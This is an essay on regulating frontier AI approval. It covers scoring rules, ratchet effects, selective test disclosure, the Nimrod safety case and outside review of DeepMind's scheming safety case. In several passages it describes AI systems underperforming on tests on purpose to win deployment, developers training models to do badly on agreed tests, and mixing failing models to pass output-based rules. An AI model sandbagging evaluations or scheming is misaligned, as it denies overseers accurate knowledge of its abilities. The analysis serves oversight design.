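As long as the developer can't influence *y*, the term *βy* doesn't affect which report is best, so a regulator can drop it and keep the penalty. The penalty alone is a scoring rule, a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known.

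The ratio of the two penalties determines which quantile the developer should report. If the penalty per unit is nine times as large for understating as for overstating, the best report is the 90th percentile, the level the developer thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. Weitzman recommends setting the penalties according to social costs. By that standard, a ratio of 9 to 1 is right if an unexpected point of danger does nine times as much harm as a point of needless precaution.

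An approver could apply this to a capability forecast. Before release, the developer states a level that it is 90% sure the model won't exceed when a stronger team tests it six months later. The parties agree in advance on the test, the tools and the amount of effort. After the test, the developer incurs a penalty for the error, whether the stated level was too high or too low.

Suppose a developer's evidence suggests that the later result will be between 60 and 80, with every level equally likely. The honest report is 78. If overstating costs *k* dollars per point and understating costs 9*k*, the expected penalty is 9*k* for the honest report and 29.25*k* for a report of 69. An honest developer still expects to pay something because it is uncertain about the result, but the regulator could refund a fixed sum to every developer without changing the best report. If better testing narrows the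 range from 20 points to 10, the honest developer's expected penalty falls by half. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to put effort into elicitation, which a simple ban on lying does not.

These forecasts would also have a stated error rate, which AI developers' predictions currently lack. Out of 20 honest forecasts at the 90th percentile, about two should prove too low. If the forecasts were independent, six or more would prove too low only about 1% of the time. But forecasts about the same model may all fail for the same reason, so a regulator would need results from several models before drawing conclusions.

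### When the penalty is too weak

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, so it is of little use for forecasts of catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare, and a clean record is weak evidence about their risk, just as it is for a bank's extreme losses. Forecasts of a model's dangerous abilities are easier to score because testers can measure those abilities whether or not the approver allows the release. But a test can miss an ability, so its result may be too low, and a developer that expects weak testing will give a low forecast and get a good score. The rule rewards an honest forecast of the test result, which is useful only if the test is good.

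The developer also must not control the result. Weitzman noticed that a manager who is about to miss a target may work harder to reach it, and planners welcome this because it makes output more predictable. A developer that has reported 69 has a similar reason to keep the later result near 69. It could do this by removing a dangerous ability, which would be good, but it could also train the model to do badly on the agreed test or give the testers poor access.

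Finally, the penalty has to outweigh the value of approval. In the example above, a report of 69 gets the model under a threshold of 70 and adds 20.25*k* to the developer's expected penalty. If approval is worth $300 million, *k* must be at least about $15 million, and each point of understatement must cost about $133 million. For a model closer to the threshold, the penalty has to be much larger. A developer that expects a result between 54 and 74 should report 72. Reporting 69 instead adds only 2.25*k* to its expected penalty, so each point of understatement would have to cost $1.2 billion. This kind of rule works badly close to a threshold because small understatements add little to the expected penalty.

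The regulator could reduce the problem by raising obligations gradually. If the same $300 million of obligations were spread evenly over 20 points, each point of understatement would save the developer $15 million. With penalties of $15 million per point for overstating and $285 million per point for understating, the developer would then do best to report its 90th percentile, wherever that fell in the range. These penalties are still far above California's cap, and some safeguards can't be introduced in such small steps.

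## The ratchet effect, when candour now brings stricter rules later

The penalties calculated so far cover a single release, but developers produce a new model every few months, and what they admit about one can change the terms for the next. Economists first studied this problem in Soviet planning. A factory that beat its quota earned a bonus but received a higher quota the following year, so managers learned not to beat it by much. Joseph Berliner described the practice in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) noted that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance, so a manager has to weigh today's bonus against tomorrow's harder target.

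The ratchet effect can remove most of a bonus's value. Suppose a factory earns $1 for every unit above its quota, and planners raise the next quota by half of any excess. One extra unit this year earns $1, but it makes next year's quota half a unit higher than it would have been, the following year's a quarter of a unit higher, and so on. If the manager values a dollar next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9), the lost bonuses come to 82 cents, so the extra unit is worth only 18 cents.

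Capitalist firms had the same problem. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a worker from an American tire plant around 1930. When workers there raised their earnings to $12 a day, management cut their pay per piece. After that, the workers were careful not to earn more than $7 a day.

In economics, the ratchet effect is the incentive to hide information now because revealing it would bring stricter terms later. In everyday speech, a ratchet is a change that nobody can reverse, such as public spending that rises in a war and never falls back. The economic ratchet effect can arise even if the stricter terms are easy to reverse.

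### How a regulator's freedom makes firms hide

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) worked out when a firm will hide what it can do. In their model, a planner deals with one firm for two periods. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. In each period the planner offers a payment scheme and the firm chooses how much to produce. The planner sees the output but not the firm's costs, and cannot promise in the first period what it will offer in the second.

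It is easiest to start from the end:

1. In the second period, a planner who knows that the firm is efficient offers terms that leave it no profit. A planner who is unsure has to offer terms that an inefficient firm could accept, and an efficient firm makes a profit on those.
2. An efficient firm that produces a lot in the first period therefore gives up its profit in the second.
3. If it produces only as much as an inefficient firm would, it loses some money now but may keep the later profit.

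Let *K* be what hiding costs the efficient firm now. Let *G*(*p*) be the later profit it gains by hiding, where *p* is the probability that the planner, after seeing low output, gives to the firm being inefficient. The profit is larger when the planner is more convinced. If *p*₀ is the planner's initial belief and *δ* is the discount factor, there are three cases:

- If *K* ≤ *δG*(*p*₀), the efficient firm always hides.
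- If *K* ≥ *δG*(1), it never hides.
- If *K* falls between these values, it hides some of the time.

In the middle case, efficient firms hide only some of the time. Suppose hiding costs 50. If efficient firms always hid, the planner would learn nothing from low output, and the discounted gain from hiding would be 30, too little to justify the cost. If they never hid, low output would completely convince the planner that a firm was inefficient, and the gain would be 70, so hiding would be worthwhile. They therefore hide just often enough that the planner's suspicion brings the gain down to 50.

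The planner can discourage hiding by paying more for output in the first period, so that an efficient firm loses more money by producing little. Freixas and colleagues found that, when a higher bonus has this effect, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be in a one-off deal. A regulator who can't make promises about the future may therefore have to reward honesty in advance.

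Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allowed for a continuous range of efficiency instead of two types, and got a stronger result. No first-period payment scheme, however generous, can make every type of firm reveal exactly how efficient it is. A firm producing at its most profitable level loses very little by moving slightly away from it, but gains much more later from the regulator's mistake about its efficiency. In an invented example, pretending to be *d* points less efficient costs *d*²/20 today and earns 0.9*d* later, so a one-point lie costs 0.05 and earns 0.9.

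The ratchet effect matters for raising obligations gradually with reported danger. A single threshold mostly gives developers whose models are just above it a reason to understate danger, but if the approver adjusts its scrutiny of later models to every point of reported danger, every developer has a reason to understate it slightly.

Laffont and Tirole also show that the ratchet disappears if the regulator can bind itself in advance. Its best policy is then to offer the same terms in both periods, whatever it learns in the first, so the firm can reveal its efficiency without facing stricter terms later. But in the second period the regulator has to keep terms that it knows it could improve.

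### Two ratchets in model approval

An approval gate can create this incentive in two ways. If a developer admits that a model is dangerous, the approver may examine its later models more closely, so the developer has a reason to understate danger. And if a developer demonstrates strong safeguards, the approver may make them the minimum for everyone, so the developer has a reason to conceal how good its safeguards could be or how little they cost.

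The ratchet on safeguards has precedents in environmental regulation. Freixas and colleagues mention car makers facing emissions rules as a likely case. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) lists research on firms that may hold back cleaner technology for fear of stricter standards. In AI, developers' voluntary practices have become law before, and a regulator could treat OpenAI's monitoring during reinforcement learning as proof that every developer can afford the extra computing.

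However, stricter minimums also burden rivals, which a large company may welcome. More scrutiny of its own models brings no such benefit, so the ratchet on scrutiny is probably the stronger reason for a developer to hide something. It is also the one that leads directly to understated risk.

The ratchet effect is stronger when what an approver learns about one model also applies to the next. A Soviet factory's capacity changed slowly, so its manager could hide spare capacity for years. AI models improve quickly, and the next one may cross the threshold for extra scrutiny too clearly for anyone to deny. Hiding the present model's danger would then postpone that scrutiny by only one release. Other admissions would harm the developer for longer. If it disclosed that its training method taught models to deceive testers, an approver would have reason to doubt every later model trained that way.

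Laffont and Tirole found that inducing every firm to reveal its efficiency is still not worthwhile for the regulator when efficiency changes slightly between periods. They did not study large changes, which may be closer to the situation in AI.

### What candour costs over four releases

In an invented example, an honest report costs a developer $100 million in delay now and $80 million on each of the next three models, because it leads the approver to scrutinise them more closely. The discount factor between releases is 0.9.

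| Release | Cost of candour ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 100 |
| Next | 80 | 72 |
| Second after this | 80 | 64.8 |
| Third after this | 80 | 58.3 |
| Total | 340 | 295.1 |

A regulator that looked only at the current release would set an expected penalty of just over $100 million, about a third of what is needed. If it detects 10% of understatements, the fine has to be about $2.95 billion instead of $1 billion, leaving aside the developer's own losses from an accident.

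The total depends heavily on how long the extra scrutiny lasts. If the approver never relaxes it, candour costs $820 million. A rule that can only tighten therefore makes the ratchet effect much worse. An end date for the extra scrutiny would help, even if the scrutiny is just as strict while it lasts.

Hiding a danger is less profitable if it is likely to be discovered anyway. Suppose that, before each later release, there is a 30% chance that outside testers expose the danger or that the new model makes it obvious. Once that happens, the approver imposes the same scrutiny as it would have after an honest report. The developer still avoids the first $100 million, but its expected saving on the later releases falls from $195 million to $102 million. Faster discovery reduces the incentive to hide the danger even if the regulator can't impose a fine.

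### Experiments on hiding ability

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people behave this way. Charness and colleagues ran theirs in France with 159 participants recruited from engineering and business schools. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, others played talented workers who rented it, and a computer played the less talented workers. In the first stage, the fee was fixed and each worker chose high or low output. The firm saw the output and then chose a high or low fee for the second stage, which was worth twice as much as the first.

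A talented worker who produced a lot in the first stage could expect 35 points, then 34 once the firm raised the fee. One who hid their talent got only 22.5 points in the first stage but could then earn 70. Workers chose low output 4% of the time when there was only one stage, and 61% of the time when a second stage followed. They had good reason to, because firms charged the high fee after 92% of high outputs and 12% of low ones.

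Charness and colleagues then introduced competition. When each worker could choose between two firms, talented workers hid in none of 180 cases. A firm that raised the fee risked losing the worker to the other firm, and 97% of the time at least one of the two offered the low fee. When each firm could choose between two workers, talented workers hid only 12% of the time, and one person accounted for more than half of those cases. A worker who hid might gain nothing by it, because the firm could hire somebody else in the second stage. The groups were small (only 14 people played talented workers without competition), but the differences were large.

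Letting developers choose between approvers would be a poor way to copy the first result. Rival firms wanted talented workers, but no approver has a similar reason to want dangerous models, so an approver could attract developers only by being lenient. The result with spare workers is more promising, because it suggests that people are less willing to accept a loss to mislead someone they may not deal with again.

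In other experiments, the ratchet effect took time to develop. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had students and experienced Chinese managers play a game between firms and central planners. Players moved towards hiding their firms' productivity only gradually, and never completely. Raising the stakes fivefold made them play more strategically from the start. Charness and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri in which most people revealed their ability, and the people who learned of it often failed to take advantage of it. AI developers have much more at stake, and experienced staff to think about it, so they would probably learn faster.

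Cardella and Depew had participants at a Texas university do real work instead of choosing between high and low output. Participants earned a piece rate in two periods, and for some of them, too much output in the first period meant a lower rate in the second. They held back substantially when the cut depended on their own output, but barely when it depended on their whole group's output, because each person could work at full speed and hope the others would hold back. When group members could talk beforehand, they held back again.

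An approver might weaken the ratchet on safeguards by basing new minimums on the whole industry's practice instead of one company's disclosure. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each has a large effect on the average, and they can easily talk to each other.

Cardella and Depew also found that people who held back were less productive later, probably because they had practised less. Similarly, the staff of a developer that avoids thorough testing could get worse at elicitation, which would increase the company's honest errors.

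Evidence from real workplaces is thinner, partly because outsiders rarely know how much workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment at a tree-planting firm in which workers planted less when low output might earn them a higher piece rate. But a study of American farm contracts found little sign of the ratchet effect.

### Test scores that decide later deployment

A recent formal result connects the ratchet effect directly to AI testing. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, analyses an AI system that can do worse than its best on an evaluation but not better. The system values being in use afterwards, and a higher score makes its deployment less likely. Let *V* be the value it places on deployment, *ν* the fall in its chance of deployment for each point of a revealed score, and *ω* the probability that the score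 feeds into the decision. Suppressing *s* points costs the system *s*²/2, so the cost of suppressing one more point is about *s*. The system therefore holds back until

*s* = *δVων*.

In this example, the discount factor is 0.9, deployment is worth 1,000, and each revealed point lowers the chance of deployment by one percentage point. A system that could score 80 will score 71 if the decision-makers always use the result, 75.5 if they use it half the time, and 80 if they never use it. The test measures performance perfectly in all three cases, but the more the decision-makers rely on the score, the further it falls below the system's real ability.

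Tian's result is about AI systems, so applying it to developers is an inference. A developer can't make its model score above the model's real ability either, but it can lower the score by putting less effort into elicitation, and it has a similar reason to do so if high scores restrict its later models. The effect probably has the same direction for developers, but its size in the formula depends on an assumption about how much underperforming hurts them, and nobody has measured that.

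In the example, systems with different abilities all suppress the same number of points (unless their score reaches zero), so a designer who knew the value of deployment could add the missing nine points back. A real regulator can't count on this correction, because it doesn't know how much each developer values its next release, and developers differ.

### Promises about future terms

The most direct remedy is for the approver to fix the terms for a period, for example by promising that nothing a developer discloses about its current model will change the level of scrutiny for the next two releases. In the example above, this would reduce the cost of candour from $295 million to $158 million. The approver could still delay or restrict the current model.

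If developers would otherwise hide the danger, the approver loses little by making the promise, because it gives up the use of information it wouldn't have received. It loses more if some developers would have been candid anyway. The harm could be enormous if a disclosure revealed that the next model might help someone kill thousands of people and the approver had promised to treat that model like any other.

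An approver could reserve the right to break the promise in an emergency, but the promise would then not protect the developers with the most alarming evidence, who have the most to hide. A narrow exception, written down in advance, would work better. Developers could predict which disclosures fell under it, and the promise would still cover ordinary doubts about test results and safeguards.

Developers also have to believe the promise. Freixas and colleagues point out that in principle a planner always prefers to be able to commit, because it could commit to doing whatever it would have done anyway. They suggest that planners rarely commit because they can change the rules at will, their successors may not feel bound by them, and a long-term plan has to cover information that nobody has yet. Laffont and Tirole also observe that one administration can't bind the next.

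Employers have found ways around such promises too. Cardella and Depew note that a firm can honour a promised piece rate but still move the worker to a new job with a lower one. A regulator could keep its promise about cyber testing but introduce a demanding new test for something else. A statute with fixed dates would be more credible than an agency's policy, though a legislature can amend it.

A narrower promise would limit how the approver may use a disclosure. For example, the approver could use an admission about one model to choose which tests to run on the next, but not as evidence that the next model has crossed a threshold. The developer would still face some extra testing, but the approver would judge the later model on its own results. Unlike an amnesty for self-reported problems, which would remove a penalty for past conduct, this limit protects the developer's future terms. The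 drawback is that evidence from earlier models is often informative, particularly when the new model's tests are weak.

The approver could also assign different reviewers to successive models and keep the earlier disclosures confidential. Economists have proposed a similar solution for workplaces, in which an employer commits in advance to moving workers between jobs, so that it can't later use what a worker reveals in one job to set the terms of that job. The experiment with spare workers also supports this approach. But few people are qualified to review frontier models, and a new reviewer would have to rediscover things that the last one knew. New reviewers could also still read any information that the developer has to publish.

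Finally, an approver could base future terms on how accurate a developer's report was instead of how much danger it revealed. In another of Tian's examples, two AI systems compete for one future deployment, and both put more effort into a present task because better performance improves their chances. Similarly, an approver might offer quicker review of the next model to the developer whose capability forecasts had proved most accurate. Candour could then help a developer later as well as hurt it. The approver would need good follow-up tests to check the forecasts, and the quicker review would have to be as rigorous as the usual one.

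To counter the ratchet on safeguards, a regulator would need to make a different promise. It could, for example, promise to wait two years before making one company's new safeguard compulsory for others, much as a patent gives an inventor a temporary advantage. During those two years, though, other companies could release models without a protection that the regulator knew to be practical.

### Thresholds that loosen as models approach

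Approvers may also loosen a threshold when a model gets close to it. This is easiest for companies that write their own policies, and Anthropic has redefined some of its thresholds. When a company first sets a threshold, the delay it might cause is a distant possibility. By the time a model reaches it, the delay will cost a known amount that quarter, while the benefit is a lower chance of an accident that might never have happened.

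A developer has less reason to understate risk if it expects the threshold to move rather than be enforced. If enforcement would cost it $100 million and it sees a 60% chance that the threshold will move, an honest report has an expected cost of $40 million. The developer may therefore report risk more candidly as enforcement becomes less likely. An approver should not count greater candour as success if developers that report high risk face no consequences.

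Expecting a threshold to be loosened also discourages developers from preparing for it, which can make loosening more likely. Suppose a company can spend $60 million on safeguards in advance, which would let it cross the threshold without the $100 million delay. If it is sure that the approver will enforce the threshold, it builds the safeguards. If it thinks there is an even chance of loosening, the expected cost of the delay is only $50 million, so it doesn't build them. The model then reaches the threshold without safeguards, and enforcement would cost the company the full $100 million, which puts the approver under more pressure to give way.

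Rivals may also react. A company willing to delay if its competitors do the same has little reason to delay if it expects them to change their thresholds.

Some changes are justified, because developers wrote their early thresholds before they knew much about the models or the tests. If harmless models keep crossing a threshold, it should probably be higher. The pattern of revisions can help distinguish honest corrections from changes made for the developer's convenience, just as the pattern of errors did for banks. Corrections should sometimes tighten the rules, and they shouldn't cluster just before valuable releases.

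A simple safeguard is to keep the old threshold for any model already in training when someone proposes loosening it. The company could still correct a mistake, but the correction would not apply to the release that prompted it. Sometimes this would delay a harmless model because of a rule that everyone agrees is wrong. Approvers could require a similar notice period before tightening a threshold, which would weaken the ratchet on scrutiny, but the public would bear the risk during the wait. It is reasonable to make a developer wait longer for a looser threshold than for a stricter one, even though this gives the developer some reason to hide what it knows.

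## Choosing which tests to run and which results to show

A developer that wants a low risk estimate, for this release or the next, can leave out a bad result or skip the test that would have produced one, without writing anything false. But according to a well-known argument in economics, leaving out a result shouldn't help.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose every developer has measured its model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and the risks are spread evenly. A developer can prove its result or keep quiet, but can't fake it. If nobody disclosed anything, the approver would assume the average, 50, so every developer below 50 would do better by disclosing. The silent developers would then all be above 50, so the approver would assume 75, and those between 50 and 75 would disclose too. The assumed risk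 rises to 87.5, then to about 94, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer at 100 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

It works only if the approver knows that a result exists. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts, Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails when some people have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. In the example, let *q* be the share of developers that have a result. Those with a risk above some level *x* keep quiet and pass for developers that never ran the test. The approver assigns *x* to everyone who is silent, and the numbers balance when

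*x* = 100 / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

If three-quarters of developers have a result, *x* is about 67 and half of all developers are silent. Half of the silent developers never tested and have an average risk of 50, and the other half are hiding results that average 83. The approver therefore treats a silent developer with a risk of 95 as if its risk were 67, low enough to pass a threshold of 70. Even if 99% of developers have a result, those with results above 91 still hide them, and these are the results the approver most needs.

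*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists two more obstacles to unravelling: disclosure may be costly, and readers may be naive. Both apply to AI. The details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, so a company with nothing to hide may have a good reason to withhold them, and a company with something to hide can give the same reason. A reader who doesn't know which tests are normally run won't notice that one is missing.

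A developer is more likely to hide part of its record than all of it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of an investment fund that trades privately before it opens to the public. Outsiders don't know how long it traded privately, so the fund can drop its early losses and present the rest as its whole record. An AI developer that has tested six versions of a model could similarly report only the tests of the sixth.

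### Deciding not to look

Making disclosure compulsory may discourage people from investigating, as the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994, because they would have to disclose whatever they found. In 2012 he and Mitchell Polinsky applied this to product risks. If what firms know is fixed, compulsory disclosure is better for consumers, but voluntary disclosure may lead firms to learn more, because they can keep quiet about bad news.

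An approval gate can make this problem severe. Suppose the approver assigns an untested model a risk score of 50 and approves anything below 70. A developer that doesn't test gets an approval worth $300 million. If it tests and has to publish the result, it has a 30% chance of losing the approval, so testing costs it $90 million on average even if the test itself is free. If it could hide a bad result, testing would do it no harm, and its engineers might learn about a problem they could fix.

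Economists call this strategic ignorance. The approver can discourage it by treating an untested model as dangerous, so that a developer must test to get approval. But the developer can still choose how thoroughly to test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) examines a sender that pays more for more precise evidence and then decides what to show. Even a developer that must show everything can save money and avoid bad news by running a weak test, as the careless developer in the earlier example did.

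### Passing a test by luck

Even a properly run test sometimes passes a bad product by chance. Drug regulators have dealt with this for decades, with applicants who know more about the drug than the regulators do. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that ordinary significance tests are not incentive-compatible in this setting, because a company that knows its drug is a placebo may still find a trial worth the money.

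Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) give an invented example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. A trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and 5% of ineffective drugs pass by luck. A company with an ineffective drug therefore gains $40 million on average by applying, which is 5% of $1 billion minus the cost of the trial. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and 80% of effective drugs pass, then 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

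To deter companies with bad products, the regulator must keep the chance of a lucky pass below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. In this example, the limit is 1%. If approval were worth only $100 million, the limit would be 10%, and the 5% standard would already be strict enough. Because the limit depends on how much money is at stake, a regulator that used one standard for everything would be too lenient with the most profitable products and would needlessly reject some good products of low value.

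Bates and colleagues applied this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that the trials for one drug cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo.

| Rule | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both must succeed | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
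| One trial with a stricter standard | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, either may succeed | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The first and last rules use the same two trials. A placebo is about 80 times as likely to pass if one success is enough, which is also what happens when a company can run two trials and show the regulator only the better one. (The agency is usually stricter than this, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one failure.)

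Retries make the problem worse. In the $1 billion example, a company that could repeat the trial until it passed would need 20 attempts on average. It would spend $200 million and net $800 million on a drug that doesn't work. If the chance of a lucky pass were only 0.5%, this would cost $2 billion, so the company would not try.

AI tests are much cheaper to repeat than drug trials. If a rerun costs $30,000 and approval is worth $300 million, the chance of a lucky pass has to be below 1 in 10,000 to make rerunning the test unprofitable. Few tests of dangerous abilities could meet that standard, so an approver would do better to limit or count the attempts. Bates and colleagues also assume that the applicant can't secretly influence the result, but an AI developer can do so by testing lightly, and a stricter statistical standard doesn't prevent this.

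They suggest allowing the applicant a larger profit when its evidence is stronger, instead of simply passing or failing the product. The applicant may choose how its reward depends on the evidence, as long as a bad product would on average earn back no more than the cost of the trial. An approver of AI models could do something similar by widening access to a model in stages, though even a small first stage could be too dangerous if the model might help someone cause a catastrophe.

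### How a mixture of failing systems can pass

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, extended this approach to AI rules with more complicated requirements. They asked when a regulator that sees only a system's outputs can deter every bad provider and keep every good one. They proved that this is possible only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. (The condition is sufficient too, apart from a technical requirement about borderline cases.)

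Many sensible rules break this condition. Suppose a rule lets a system comply with at most 10% of dangerous biology requests and 10% of dangerous cyber requests. Model A complies with 16% of the biology requests and 2% of the cyber requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. If a company sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined system complies with 9% of each kind on average and passes, although the company hasn't improved either model.

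A checklist of separate thresholds is usually vulnerable to mixing. Even if failing one item means failing the whole checklist, models that would each fail alone can pass when mixed, because each dilutes the other's worst score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider mixed three prohibited systems in equal parts. The provider got a licence from a regulator that compared its outputs with each prohibited system separately, but not from one that also tested against mixtures of the three.

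The regulator can protect itself by refusing any system that a mixture of failing systems could imitate. In the biology and cyber example, that means refusing every system whose two rates add to more than 10%. But it would have to turn away an honest developer with a rate of 6% on each. It could instead limit the average of the two rates, because mixing systems with bad averages can't produce a good average. But that limit would let an excellent cyber score make up for a terrible biology score, which is hard to accept when either failure could kill people.

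The theorem probably matters less for approving a single frontier model than for regulating a service from the outside. An approver that knows a service uses two models can test each one separately. Mixing models also does little to hide a dangerous ability from a test that allows many attempts, because a persistent user will eventually reach the more capable model. But the theorem shows that a regulator can't enforce every reasonable list of requirements from outputs alone, however much data it collects.

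### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case gives its author more freedom than a test does, because the author also chooses the argument. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and met a hot pipe. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed this danger. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated why, and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

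The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the 2004 handover meetings, it gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

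BAE's silence is a clear example of understatement. But the gaps were in its reports, and neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, checked those reports properly. The team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Requiring BAE to disclose every hazard might have achieved little, since nobody was reading closely enough to use the information.

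The wish for approval was only one of the causes. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and a target to cut costs by 20%, and the ministry's staff seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe. Wishful thinking made them easy to mislead. People who approve AI models could start to think the same way after many releases without a disaster, particularly if the company's earlier models have made it a lot of money.

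In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described military safety cases more generally as "self-fulfilling prophesies". The people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Many were written by consultants who had never seen the aircraft, and auditors checked the process but not the quality of the argument. Very few people at the Nimrod's base had known that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", bringing the work in-house and giving the people who fly and repair the aircraft a major role.

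### In defence of safety cases

In the same speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable, and he did not want to abolish them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) draws the same lesson from the Nimrod, that safety cases are crucial to safety but only if people use them well. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, is more critical of the whole approach. She has suggested that reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe, to counter the author's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

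The British military kept safety cases after the accident. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from its aviation regulator, the MAA, explains why. A safety case started early can lead to design changes while they are still cheap. Engineers use it to decide which tests to run and to record why they rejected alternatives, and operators can point out where the argument doesn't match what they do. The manual also separates the person who prepares the argument from the regulator who accepts it. It compares a safety case to a lawyer's argument in court, which the other side can cross-examine.

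Feakins and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence, though they think his criticism applies to many AI safety cases. They also note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, so a new name doesn't seem to be what fixed the problem.

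A good safety case at least gives critics something specific to attack. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

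*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about four person-months on this argument. They found that the safety case did not define severe harm. It also did not specify whether it covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory, or what "internal deployment" meant in a company with about 185,000 employees. It offered little evidence that normal oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

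Barrett and colleagues also looked for cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software mistake. These examples weaken DeepMind's assumption by showing that one accepted change can do enormous damage. They don't refute it, because they were accidents and DeepMind's claim was about deliberate sabotage. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a saboteur might have to hide its intentions to avoid colleagues' suspicion.

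None of this shows that DeepMind understated the risk. The company listed several weaknesses itself, and the reviewers weren't sure whether it had used the document to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing both the argument and the tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. They found the problems with very little contact with the company, whereas the Nimrod's reviewers had the reports and didn't read them. But a single round of criticism took four person-months, which is a lot of work when developers release new models every few months.

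### Naming the tests in advance

The most direct remedy for missing results is for the developer and approver to agree on the tests before the developer runs them. The approver then knows which results should exist, so it can treat a missing one as bad news. In the earlier example, *q* rises to 1 and unravelling works again. They should also agree on how the developer will score each test and which result will count as crossing the threshold. Otherwise the developer can run every promised test and afterwards blame an alarming score on a fault in the test.

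Fixed tests, however, become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a test question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. It becomes less informative as models improve, or when developers train their models on similar questions. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its release. Publishing the exact questions would therefore let developers prepare their models for the test without making them safer. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures and keeping the current questions secret, which is a sensible compromise for approval tests as well.

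The developer should also be free to add tests, as long as it still reports every test in the original plan. After Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI's staff put together a second set of flaws. A rule that counted only the tests named in advance would have ignored that second set.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also mislead an approver by reporting only what the model can do, or only what it refuses to do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that most companies were reporting only one of these. They tested four older models on potentially dangerous chemistry, using questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

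These two models would have looked equally dangerous in a report on ability alone, while a report on refusals alone would have made o1 look safe without showing how useful it could be to a thief who removed its safeguards. Requiring both results adds little work, because developers need both to manage the risk anyway. It also lets the approver see whether the case for release depends on the model being weak or its safeguards being strong. But the developer can still choose easy tests for both reports, so this requirement works best alongside an agreed plan.

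### A record of every test

An agreed plan doesn't stop a developer from running a test several times and reporting the best result. Suppose a model's scores on a test average 74, with a standard deviation of 5 points. It has a 21% chance of scoring below a threshold of 70 on one run. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, the chance is 70%. An approver that sees all five scores can take the average.

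To be useful, the record has to include each test when it starts, before anyone knows the result. Software could do this automatically, and a later law could require developers to keep the record. The main difficulty is volume, because developers run automated tests on many versions of a model during training. An approver who received the full record might read as little as the Nimrod's reviewers did. The approver could instead ask for a short summary of how many times the developer ran each important test and on which versions, then check a random sample of the entries against the full record.

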